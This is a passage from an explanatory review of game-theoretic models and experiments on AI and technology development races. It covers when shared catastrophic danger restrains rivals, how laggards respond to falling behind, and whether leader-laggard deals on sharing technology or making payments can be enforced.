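Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified competing at the frontier partly by pointing to their rivals' shortcomings. The same arithmetic would restrain a developer that thought its own work was more dangerous than its rival's. If it put its rival's chance of safety at 55 percent and its own at 50 percent, it would wait until the technology was worth 30, or 40 if the loss from a disaster were 200. People who have chosen to compete probably rarely see their own work as the more dangerous.

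### When waiting might lead both to hold back

In this comparison, Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys at the same risk. In nuclear deterrence, which Tan uses as a contrast, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't either, so waiting is worth about 0. With the numbers above, striking first would be worthwhile only above 120, and that threshold would rise with the severity of a disaster.

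What if a state is unsure what its rival will do? Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the state waits, and suppose that nothing changes if both wait. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − p)D when the winner takes everything, and deploying is better only when V is above

(I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D) / p.

The disaster cost cancels only if q, the chance that the rival will deploy, is exactly 1. If q is 90 percent, the threshold is 30 instead of 20 at a disaster cost of 100, and 120 at a disaster cost of 1,000. If the technology is worth 60 and the disaster cost is 100, a state should deploy only when it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival would deploy in its place. At a disaster cost of 1,000, it should be more than 96 percent sure.

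A greater shared danger can make rivals hold back when there is some hope of mutual restraint, because each side needs to be more certain that its rival will deploy before it deploys too. But if each state is certain the other will deploy, both will still deploy, however bad the disaster would be.

Leaders of AI companies have said their restraint depends on their rivals'. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that such an agreement could be enforced (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

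The assumption of equal risk can also fail, because a rival that deploys later may deploy something safer. In Tan's model, the chance that the technology is safe rises with time spent on safety research, but Tan compares leading with following at a single moment. If one side's restraint meant that the rival deployed technology with a 60 percent chance of being safe, instead of 50 percent, the preemption threshold would rise from 20 to 40. At a disaster cost of 1,000, it would rise to 220. Tan leaves the question of when best to deploy for future research.

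Tan says the argument applies to a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, and this narrows the conclusion considerably. Tan also accepts that a leader can return to the survival threshold if it knows its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. The gap then matters, because a long and certain lead lets the leader take the disaster into account. But a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

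### One choice and two possible outcomes

In the one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues, where the shared cost c is the same whether one or both countries accelerate, the same danger can both cancel and deter. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a 20 percent chance of being first. One country's expected payoffs are:

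| | Other country holds back | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating gains 24 against a rival that accelerates, just as in Tan's argument, but 24 − c against one that holds back. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium if c is 30 but not if it is 10. The dividing line is

c = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

where A and B are the values of being first and second, and x is the chance that a country wins if only the other accelerates.

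Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which the countries earn income each round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and each country sticks to one strategy. With c at 10, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if a country earns at least 1.6 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. With c at 30, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even if accelerating alone earns up to 0.67 more per round. Current income can therefore sustain restraint when the shared danger is too small to do so by itself, or prevent restraint when the danger would otherwise be large enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also reports that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

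The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. If a catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + k), which is 10 percent when k is 9 and 1 percent when k is 99. This is Tan's survival threshold with no investment cost, solved for the probability instead of the prize. The post and Tan therefore agree about when deployment is worthwhile for its own sake, but disagree about whether rivals can ever reach a situation where their decision depends on that.

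The severity of a defeat does not affect the post's dividing line, but a side that would suffer a worse defeat needs more assurance before it will wait, because wrongly trusting a rival is more dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping an agreement. If the chance of catastrophe without the agreement is 10 percent, a side gains by breaking it only if doing so gives that side at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the threshold is 70 percent. Doubling the chance of catastrophe makes little difference here because defeat is assumed to be just as bad as catastrophe.

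*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues for restraint mostly in words. Its payoff table gives each side 3 if neither races, and gives a lone racer 4 and its rival 0. Because of the severe risks, it lowers each side's payoff from 2 to 1 if both race. With these payoffs, each side should still race whatever the other does, so the added danger makes the outcome worse without changing either side's choice. The choice would change if the danger also lowered the lone racer's payoff below 3, and the paper does say that risks such as extinction may be worse than the table implies. Its stronger point is that one side's conduct affects how likely the other is to race, which a table of simultaneous choices leaves out.

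In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if losing control would do enough harm, each state's best choice is to pause even if its rival races. This is possible only if one side's pause lowers the total risk while the other side continues. Tan and Abraham and colleagues assume that it does not. Closing an accident-prone laboratory would lower the total risk because there would be one fewer place for an accident to happen, but pausing work on a technology would not if the rival would still deploy it at the same time and with the same risk.

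### Danger that builds up as the frontier advances

Fudenberg and Koh replace the single decision to deploy with a choice of speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g below 1. The risk of disaster is zero until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

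A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises. Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. A racing firm then moves past the safety threshold at a speed of 0.5. Racing together instead of pacing together adds

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5

to the growth rate of each firm's profit. If the rival races anyway, racing instead of keeping to the pace of safety adds

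(1 − g)α = 1,

because the rival does the same damage to the firm's profit in either case. These two growth rates are the cutoffs against which Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger.

The hazard may keep rising the longer the firms race, so it is converted into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising one. Racing at all times is then compared with pacing, in which firms that are level at the threshold keep to the speed of safety and a firm that is behind races to catch up.

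- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and level firms at the threshold can't keep pacing forever.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a grim-trigger threat. If the hazard can never rise above the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing only when both firms would rather pace together than race together. With the profits assumed here, this condition gives the same lower cutoff of 0.5, so the threat does not stop firms that see too little danger from racing.

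A moderately dangerous technology can therefore do more harm than a very dangerous one. If the hazard is a constant 0.4 beyond the safety threshold, firms that race suffer a disaster after 2.5 units of time on average. If the hazard is a constant 1.1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, and level firms that pace from the threshold face no risk.

Faster safety research encourages restraint here, unlike in cases of risk compensation. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a racing firm gains less ground on safety, and the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then rule out the racing equilibrium, which it could not do at g = 0.5.

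### What the gap does when danger restrains

In Fudenberg and Koh's case, the leader gains by slowing down only if its rival later does the same. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. The leader starts at the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of the laggard, and can either race or advance only as fast as safety does until the laggard catches up. The table gives the leader's expected profits as a multiple of its initial profit rate. The 0.3699 is calculated from the paper's formulas.

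| Leader's choice | Laggard paces after catching up | Laggard always races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
| Race | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

Against a rival that always races, slowing down gains only 0.2 units of time without risk, which is worth slightly less than the lead lost.

The gap also explains why danger can deter a firm even when its rival is certain to race. Only the more advanced firm adds to the hazard, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer until the laggard draws level. When the firms are level, slowing down makes neither safer, because the rival takes the lead and the hazard rises just as fast. Tan's cancellation therefore holds in this model between level firms, if each is certain that the other will always race. Above the upper cutoff, neither firm can reasonably be certain of that, because a rival that got ahead would itself gain by slowing down for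 a while.

A leader at the safety threshold waits only if the gap is small enough, which with the numbers above means below about 0.29. With a larger gap, waiting for the laggard and then pacing together is worse for the leader than racing forever, because the leader would have to hold back for longer and give up more of its advantage.

Shared danger does not restrain firms that have already incurred most of it, so the distance past the safety threshold also matters. In this model, a powerful system already in use remains dangerous during a pause until safety knowledge catches up. In the example, the hazard rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold. A pause carries a 6 percent chance of disaster if the frontier is 0.1 past the threshold, 44 percent at 0.3, and 93 percent at 0.65. At about 0.65, even two firms that are level race on instead of pausing. Racing makes disaster certain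 eventually, but a pause would probably end in disaster too, and racing brings higher profits until then.

Restraint closes the gap in this model, whereas Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing deal keeps it constant. If the two firms in the example instead agreed to pace with the gap fixed at 0.1, each would get 0.4 times its initial profit rate. If the laggard is allowed to catch up, the leader gets 0.37 times its initial rate and the laggard gets 0.47 times its own, and their total profits are about 3 percent higher. The leader would prefer to keep the gap fixed, but this would not improve safety, because the laggard's progress below the frontier harms nobody in this model, unlike in Stafford and Trager's.

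### How far the frontier goes before the firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh make two changes to suit a different kind of danger. A firm that stops can never restart, and the hazard comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology, so no further risk remains once both firms have stopped. Each firm advances at speed 1 until it stops, and its rival immediately sees that it has stopped.

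They find that danger stops the race under these conditions, and they calculate limits on how far the frontier can go. It always reaches at least the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. It never goes past the point where a firm would stop if it believed that a level rival was about to stop too. At that point, the gain from going further no longer outweighs the risk, even if the firm holds this optimistic belief. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same.

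In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with technology. Advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level. The rate falls towards 0.3 for a leader whose rival is stuck at the start, because the leader already has almost the whole market. The hazard grows from its starting level by a factor of about 1.5 for each unit of progress (an exponential rate of 0.4). The next table uses these formulas.

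| Starting hazard | Best stopping point for the firms together | Earliest the frontier can stop | Latest the frontier can stop | Chance of disaster by the latest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.75 | 3.09 | 5.20 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Fudenberg and Koh prove in general, for both limits, that a higher hazard makes the firms stop sooner. In this example it also lowers the total chance of disaster at the latest stopping point. But the firms still go too far. At a starting hazard of 0.4, two firms that chose together would not develop the technology at all, because joint progress raises their profits by only 0.3 per unit. When they compete, they take it to at least 0.94. Each firm goes further because it also gains by taking market share from its rival, which adds nothing to their total profits.

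A leader with a distant rival has less to gain from further progress than a firm in a close race, so the gap affects how far the frontier advances. This agrees with the view that close races are the most dangerous, though here the danger comes from going too far rather than from skimping on safety. The upper limit on the frontier depends on each firm seeing immediately that its rival has stopped. If firms find out late enough, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

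### Evidence that people respond to danger

These models assume that decision-makers weigh the danger correctly. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some reason to doubt this. Players who chose unsafe development built up a chance of a setback, which was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent. There was no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent caps in how often players chose the unsafe option. The rival's behaviour mattered more. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

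Tan's argument can't explain this result, because the risk was private and the loss did not cancel out. If anything, the experiment casts some doubt on private liability as a remedy, though the stakes were far smaller than those a state or large company would face. Participants responded strongly to their opponent's last move, which fits models in which restraint depends on what each side expects of the other.

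Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people now take the danger more seriously. They cite surveys showing public concern and a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. But most of the signatories weren't the people deciding how fast to develop AI. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were giving their loudest warnings. Cancellation would explain that, and so would Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, in which both sides would rather slow down but neither expects the other to. Or the people in charge may not have believed the warnings.

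## Whether laggards give up, keep working or gamble

How a gap affects a race depends largely on how the laggard responds. In Stafford and Trager's model, a distant laggard may drop out or race on, and in the model of Stafford and colleagues it may gamble on an unsafe shortcut. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1980s in models of patent races, where firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery gets the prize. In these patent models, the loser forfeits only what it spent and one firm's accidents don't hurt another, so they show the effect of being ahead or behind on its own.

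### How a small lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race between two firms that do research at the same fixed rate, one of which starts slightly earlier. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss. In the only equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats, the later firm drops out at once, however short the head start.

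The follower gives up now because it can foresee that it would leave later anyway. Early research costs more than it returns, but later research is profitable. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing pays even against an active rival. From then on, it would stay in whatever the follower did. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would leave. Leaving now saves the money it would have spent in the meantime.

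A follower that drops out may be giving up a chance of winning almost as good as the leader's, but it cannot become the favourite because both firms gain experience at the same speed. Fudenberg and colleagues find that the smallest lead settles the race only when "leapfrogging" is impossible, meaning that the follower cannot jump into the lead in expected progress.

### An example with steps

Their last model allows leapfrogging because each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Two firms race to complete a given number of steps. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step or sprint two steps. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and an exact tie gives each an even chance. Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and a sprint costs 3.

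If the leader has one step to go and the follower has two, both choose at random in equilibrium, with the leader sprinting 70 percent of the time and the follower 20 percent. If the leader were sure the follower would quit, it would take the cheap single step, but then the follower could sprint, tie, and expect 10 for a cost of 3. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader would be wasting money. A follower that sprints has a 30 percent chance of meeting a slow leader, so its expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0, and being one step behind is therefore worth nothing.

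This also explains why a follower two steps behind quits. Sprinting would take 3 from its payoff and at best bring it within one step of the leader, a position worth 0. The leader then finishes without sprinting.

Firms waste the most when they are tied. If two tied firms each have four steps to go, both sprint to the end and each expects 10 − 6 = 4, for a total of 8. If one firm instead had four steps to go and a two-step lead, it would walk to the finish and keep 16, while the other would get 0, for a total of 16.

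Raising the prize or making defeat painful doesn't bring back a follower that is two steps behind. If the loser also suffered a loss of 20, the difference between winning and losing would double, but the follower still couldn't change the outcome. In the earlier model, by contrast, discovery is random, so the follower could win by luck. A large enough prize would then let both firms profit from racing to the end, and the follower would stay.

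The result also depends on how quickly rivals can observe each other's progress. As the delay shrinks towards zero, a follower drops out even at the smallest gap, and the firms compete only when they are level. In this model, races end sooner when firms have good intelligence about each other's research than when that research is secret.

### Races with more than one hurdle

A laggard can also leapfrog the leader if the research has stages. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a race in which a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can start work on the final one. A firm that started late may get lucky in the first stage, and its chance of winning then jumps.

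Suppose the patent is worth 100, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and a firm in the second stage pays 10 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year. Being alone in the second stage is then worth 40 by the paper's formulas, and sharing it with a rival is worth 22 to each firm. The first stage costs 6 a year and has the same success rate.

While both firms are in the first stage, each pays 6 a year for a chance worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 a year, so both compete. Once one makes the preliminary discovery, the other quits, because it would be paying 6 a year for a chance worth only 0.2 × 22 = 4.4. Both firms would expect a small loss from the race if neither ever quit, but it still makes sense for both to begin.

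When progress depends on a few uncertain breakthroughs, the gap between rivals matters little until one of them makes a breakthrough, and then it matters a great deal. More rivals will therefore stay in such a race than in one where progress is steady and visible.

### Why a follower might work harder than the leader

Later models let firms choose how hard to work at each point. In models like the one Harris and Vickers published in 1987, a race has several stages, and each takes a random time to complete. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) summarises their predictions. Competition is fiercest when the firms are level. When one is ahead, the follower spends less than the leader and slows down as it falls further behind, so it tends to lose more ground. One reason is that research is worth more near the finish, where success brings the prize itself and not just the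 right to start another stage.

These models assume that past work within a stage counts for nothing. A firm that has worked on a problem for five years is no closer to solving it than one that began this morning. Doraszelski drops this assumption and gives each firm a hazard of making the discovery, here its chance of success per unit of time, equal to

λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current research effort and z is the knowledge it has accumulated. The weights λ and γ measure how much current and past work contribute, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge brings diminishing or increasing returns. If the cost of effort is u²/2, a firm's best effort is

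u = λ(P − V) + V′,

where P is the prize, V is what the firm's present position is already worth, and V′ is the value of one more unit of knowledge.

The leader gains less than the follower by winning now instead of later, because its position is already worth more. It can also spend less because its existing knowledge will keep helping it. Doraszelski solves the model numerically and finds that the follower outspends the leader at every gap when returns to knowledge are constant or diminishing. With increasing returns, a follower that knows very little spends less than the leader at first, and outspends it only after building up enough knowledge.

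When only accumulated knowledge affects the chance of discovery, the follower spends more than the leader but always cuts its spending as the leader learns more. When current effort counts too, a follower with a fair amount of knowledge may respond to the leader's progress by spending more, because the race will probably end soon and the heavy spending won't have to last long. A larger prize makes this response more likely. In Doraszelski's main example, firms cut their spending in response to a rival's progress if the prize is a tenth of its original size, and raise it if the prize is ten times its original size.

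The model also implies that, if the two firms' total knowledge is held fixed, their combined spending is highest when one is ahead, unless there are increasing returns. This casts doubt on the idea that races are always most intense between equals.

Doraszelski's motivating example is the race to sequence the human genome. Celera Genomics, a company, challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998 and, by Doraszelski's account, started as the underdog but finished a draft first, in 2000. The case shows that a laggard can persist and win, but it fits poorly with the claim that leaders ease off, because the public project meanwhile moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace.

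### When the usual method becomes too expensive

A laggard can also change its method. In Andrews (2016), *Two Ways to the Top*, firms compete to improve the quality of a product, and the gap is the number of quality steps between them. A firm can use a standard method or a "crazy" one that is less likely to work. The standard method becomes more expensive as a firm falls behind, because the firm has to acquire the knowledge and skills the leader already has. The crazy method doesn't use that knowledge, so its cost doesn't depend on the gap. One success with either method puts the follower ahead.

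A follower that has only the standard method becomes discouraged and puts in less effort as the gap grows. If it can also try a long shot, it switches to that once it is far enough behind, and its effort then stops falling. If the long shot works a quarter as often for the same effort, switching can be worthwhile only if the standard method costs more than four times as much per unit of effort.

Andrews illustrates this with two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, Bednorz and Müller. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected organic compounds to yield superconductors that worked at higher temperatures. Neither man was an expert in these compounds, and catching up would have been hard. They tried a class of metal oxides instead, though few thought the project would succeed, and achieved superconductivity at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record.

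If the long shot becomes cheaper, followers far behind work harder. But when the gap is small, both firms work less, because falling behind is less harmful and pulling ahead is less profitable.

A follower that tries an unconventional method in Andrews's model gambles with its own money, whereas a laggard in the model of Stafford and colleagues gambles with everyone's safety, and does so only if it fears defeat enough. In both models, a laggard far behind the leader may turn to a method that it would reject if it were level. Whether an unconventional method is also dangerous depends on the technology, and nothing in Andrews's model implies that it is.

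### What people do in laboratory races

Experimenters have tested several of these predictions by paying people to act as firms. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the model of Harris and Vickers and found only limited support. Players who were level invested more near the end of the race, as predicted, though this may have reflected a wider tendency to invest more as a race progressed. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the races did not approach monopoly as the gap widened. These results favour models in which laggards continue their research over those in which a modest gap makes them drop out.

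Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' step race in 470 two-player races with 94 participants. In each round, a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. A player who invested gained an extra point if the rival had invested too. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. Some pairs started level, and in others one player led by two or four points. In long races the players started at or near zero, and in short races both started with at least eight points.

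In theory, a player who starts two or more points behind should invest nothing, and the leader should invest 1 per round until finishing. Players who are level should each invest 2. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time, but those behind did not give up as completely as predicted. The next table shows the average investment per round by a player's position at the start of the round.

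| Sessions and type of race | Behind | Ahead | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long races first: long races | 1.10 | 1.58 | 1.63 |
| Long races first: short races | 0.95 | 1.62 | 1.85 |
| Short races first: short races | 0.97 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Short races first: long races | 0.59 | 1.36 | 1.68 |

As the theory predicts, players invested most when level, less when ahead and least when behind. Investment was also slightly lower for each further point a player trailed by. But players who were behind still invested about half as much as level players, and leaders invested more than they needed to against a rival who should have quit.

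Followers invested less in the second half of a session, whichever type of race came first. In sessions that began with short races, their average investment fell from 0.97 to 0.59. This suggests that some persistence comes from inexperience, and that people learn to give up after losing a few times. A government or company racing for a decisive technology gets no such practice, so beginners' behaviour may be a better guide to how it would act.

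Followers invested more if both players had invested in the previous round and had therefore received the extra point. Kassab and Xie interpret this as a sign that gaining knowledge from a rival encourages investment. But only followers who had invested in the previous round could have received the extra point, so they may just have been people who tend to keep investing.

The stakes in the experiment were very different from those in a race for a dangerous technology. The prize was worth 5 Canadian dollars, losers bore only their own costs, and followers who quit faced no further harm. More followers might have persisted if quitting had still left them to live with a rival's victory, so the experiment probably understates how long a fearful laggard would keep going.

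### What it is worth to draw level

A laggard may have to catch up before it can take the lead, so its effort should depend on how much being level is worth. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 86 participants in Zurich. In each period, a player who was ahead earned 200 points and one who was behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 points each in one version of the game and nothing in the other. One player at a time could buy a chance of moving up a step, at a price that rose with the square of the chance. A 25 percent chance cost 37.5 points, and a 50 percent chance cost 150. Laggards had 30 percentage points added to their chance for free, to reflect that copying is easier than inventing.

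After each period, the game had either a 10 percent chance of ending (a long horizon) or an 80 percent chance (a short one). The next table gives approximate first-round investments, calculated from the differences that Aghion and colleagues report. Each investment is expressed as the percentage points it added to the chance of success.

| Position and horizon | Level players earn 100 each | Level players earn nothing |
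|---|---|---|
| Level, long | 28 | 38 |
| Level, short | 21 | 27 |
| Behind, long | 30 | 24 |
| Behind, short | 26 | 15 |

When ties paid nothing, players who were level tried harder to get ahead, and laggards tried less hard to catch up. A laggard then needed two successes to earn anything, and the game would probably end before the second if the horizon was short. Laggards' investment fell by 42 percent with a short horizon and by 20 percent with a long one.

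A race for a single decisive breakthrough resembles the version of the experiment in which ties pay nothing, because catching up earns nothing by itself. The experiment suggests that laggards in such a race become discouraged, especially when the end seems near. But if partial progress earns money, as in Stafford and Trager's model, laggards have a reason to continue even if they never win. When a tie paid half the leader's income in the experiment, laggards invested about as much as tied players.

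No player in this experiment could be more than one step behind, and a player who was ahead could not invest. The results therefore provide no evidence about large gaps and no comparison between leaders and laggards.

In a second experiment, 118 participants competed in pairs in races of 50 periods, taking turns to invest, and could fall more than one step behind. Harsher competition, which punishes ties more, made level positions less common, by about 5 percentage points for each of two increases in severity. It also raised the highest technology level that pairs reached, from an average of 11.7 steps to 13.5. Laggards one step behind invested more under harsher competition in early periods and less in later ones. With plenty of time left, the hope of taking the lead seems to have outweighed the poor reward for catching up.

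Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races that went on indefinitely and offered more than one prize. In most versions of their game, one player tended to become entrenched in the lead. In theory, small changes to the game should have decided whether competition lasted or collapsed, but people's strategies changed much less than the theory predicted. Their behaviour was better described by a model in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more.

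That result matters for every model with a sharp threshold. In the worked example of the gambling laggard, a slightly lower chance of success removed most of the danger because the laggard switched completely from gambling to waiting. Real decision-makers would probably change their behaviour more gradually, so some laggards would gamble below the threshold and some would wait above it.

### Whether laggards take more dangerous risks

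The patent-race experiments can't show whether laggards gamble with safety, because participants chose only how much to invest. The closest evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which players who had fallen behind turned to unsafe development. This supports the assumption that a poor position makes people accept more risk. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't test the harder part of the theory, that a laggard will risk a disaster that would also ruin everyone else. Some people would hold back if other people might suffer, while some might be more willing to gamble if their rival would share the loss.

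A laggard can also move from one response to another during the same race. It may work steadily while it has a realistic chance of catching up, then reduce its research as the gap widens. If it can leave the race without further harm, it may then give up. If it can't, a long shot becomes more attractive at the point where ordinary research no longer seems worthwhile. A laggard that is cutting its investment may therefore still be dangerous.

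### Laggards in military races

States have less freedom than firms to leave a race. A firm that abandons a product can put its money into another, but a state that stops work on a weapon still faces a rival that has it. Koubi's 1999 study of military technology races, published in *International Organization*, predicts that a laggard nation works harder the further it falls behind. This is the opposite of what the multistage patent models predict, and a stronger claim than Doraszelski's finding that a follower may outspend the leader.

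The missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union fits part of this prediction. The Americans worked harder when they believed they were behind, first in satellites and then in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union did not drop out either, although in 1961 it had only a tenth as many missiles as the United States. Neither side behaved like the follower in the step race, which quits once it is two steps behind.

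But the American build-up continued after 1961, when the United States knew it was well ahead. A theory in which effort comes mainly from the laggard doesn't explain that. Missile totals are also an imperfect measure of a technology race, because they reflect how many weapons a state chose to build as well as its efforts to develop better ones. The record is better evidence for the assumption that a state keeps working when it is behind than for the claim that its effort grows with the gap.

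## Whether a deal between leader and laggard can be kept

A laggard that would otherwise keep working, or gamble, can offer to stop, which is valuable to the leader. No court can enforce the deal, so each side needs a reason to keep it and a way to find out what the other is doing.

### Why payments can fail where sharing works

The simplest deal would be for the leader to pay the laggard to stop its research. A single large payment won't work, because the laggard can take the money and carry on. Stafford and Trager find that regular payments can fail too, even though the leader can end them if the laggard cheats. The reason they fail doesn't apply to sharing technology.

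While the leader pays the laggard not to race, the laggard learns nothing and the leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap grows. With each discovery the leader has less to fear from a race, so the most it would pay falls. At some point the laggard may be so far behind that it would give up even without the money, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it will want to go back to racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, which gives it a reason to stop paying even earlier. If both rivals reason back far enough in this way, there is no point at which both would start the deal.

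Suppose, for illustration, that a laggard is four discoveries behind and will give up for good at five. Racing now is worth 12 more to it than giving up, and the leader will pay at most 3 per period. If the leader makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, the payments will last 2.5 periods on average and bring in 7.5, so the laggard races. If the leader makes one in only 10 percent of periods, the payments will bring in 30, and the laggard takes them. (This holds the value of racing fixed and ignores discounting.)

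Stafford and Trager's computations follow the same pattern. Sharing works but payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is probably far off. This is because sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again.

Payments are more reliable when the laggard would never give up. In the worked case where the sharing deal held only at a gap of 2, the laggard never gives up because each ordinary discovery brings in so much income. Under the paper's rules, a laggard with no hope of winning still gains about 2.17 per period from research, and its research leaves the leader about 3.67 worse off through lost income and accidents. A payment of 3 per period would leave both better off. A leader that stopped paying would save 3 once, then lose 0.67 in every later period until the breakthrough, for a total loss of about 7 in today's value.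 So payments could hold at very large gaps, where one-for-one sharing breaks down. Stafford and Trager also report cases in which only payments work.

The leader could also compensate the laggard by letting it use a technology without teaching it how the technology works, as software companies do when they sell access over the internet. Stafford and Trager mention this option. Access would probably have the same weakness as a payment, since the laggard's own ability to race wouldn't grow.

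### Punishments that hurt both sides

The sharing deal depends on a grim trigger, the threat of a permanent race after one breach. Such a race hurts both sides, so after a breach they may prefer to forgive and start again. If the leader expects to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters it from breaking the deal.

Whether the leader keeps the deal can depend on what follows a breach. In the worked case, the gap is 2 and the leader has just made a discovery. If a breach leads to a permanent race, sharing an older discovery is worth only 0.84 more to the leader than withholding. Suppose instead that the two sides race for one period and then return to the deal if both prefer it, with the leader handing over whatever it takes to bring the gap back to 2. Under the paper's rules, withholding is then worth about 3.2 more than before, because the leader loses little from one period of racing and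 gains a lot from getting the deal back. This is more than the 0.84 advantage of sharing, so the leader would break the deal.

The laggard can prevent this by demanding compensation worth at least three quarters of that 3.2 before it stops its research again. The leader then gains nothing by breaking the deal. The laggard has good reason to demand the compensation, because the compensation goes to it. Game theorists call such an agreement renegotiation-proof, because the injured side would lose by calling off the punishment.

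So the objection rules out a simple deal in which the two sides forget a breach after a short quarrel, but not every deal. It matters most when the leader gains only slightly more by keeping the deal than by breaking it, as is the case here.

Racing to punish a rival also endangers everyone else who would suffer in a disaster. Stafford and Trager point out that an organisation whose purpose is safety therefore can't credibly threaten to race unsafely.

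This objection applies less to the pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because neither firm's strategy depends on past behaviour. A follower gains by catching up, so it has no reason to call off its response to a breach, and restraint returns without a new agreement. The objection applies fully to the grim trigger that Fudenberg and Koh also consider, since both firms would usually gain by forgiving a breach.

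### Secret research and hidden discoveries

In their basic model, Stafford and Trager assume that each side sees everything the other does. They drop this assumption in two extensions, one for each side.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while it accepts the leader's discoveries. It can't make much use of what it learns without giving itself away, so it earns nothing extra until it starts to race openly. Its secret work can also cause an accident, which exposes the work to the leader and ends the deal. But if the work goes badly without an accident, the laggard still receives the leader's older discoveries and falls no further behind.

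Some laggards would gain by cheating in this way. If the leader expects cheating, it won't share, and the two sides race. Stafford and Trager find that the deal holds when the breakthrough is probably many periods away, or when failures are very likely or very damaging. It can hold even when secret research never causes a detectable failure, because a laggard may prefer to save the cost of research and rely on what the leader provides.

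The worked case, where one discovery in ten is the breakthrough, doesn't pass this test easily. At a gap of 2, one period of secret research lowers the laggard's payoff by 1.25, including the expected harm to itself from failures, and has a 24 percent chance of cutting the gap to 1. From there, an open race plus the income from the new discovery would be worth 10.65 to the laggard, compared with −2.41 from the deal. By these figures, the laggard gains from cheating for one period unless the chance of a failure that exposes it is above roughly 42 percent. The deal held only at this gap, and even here it needs fairly good monitoring of the laggard.

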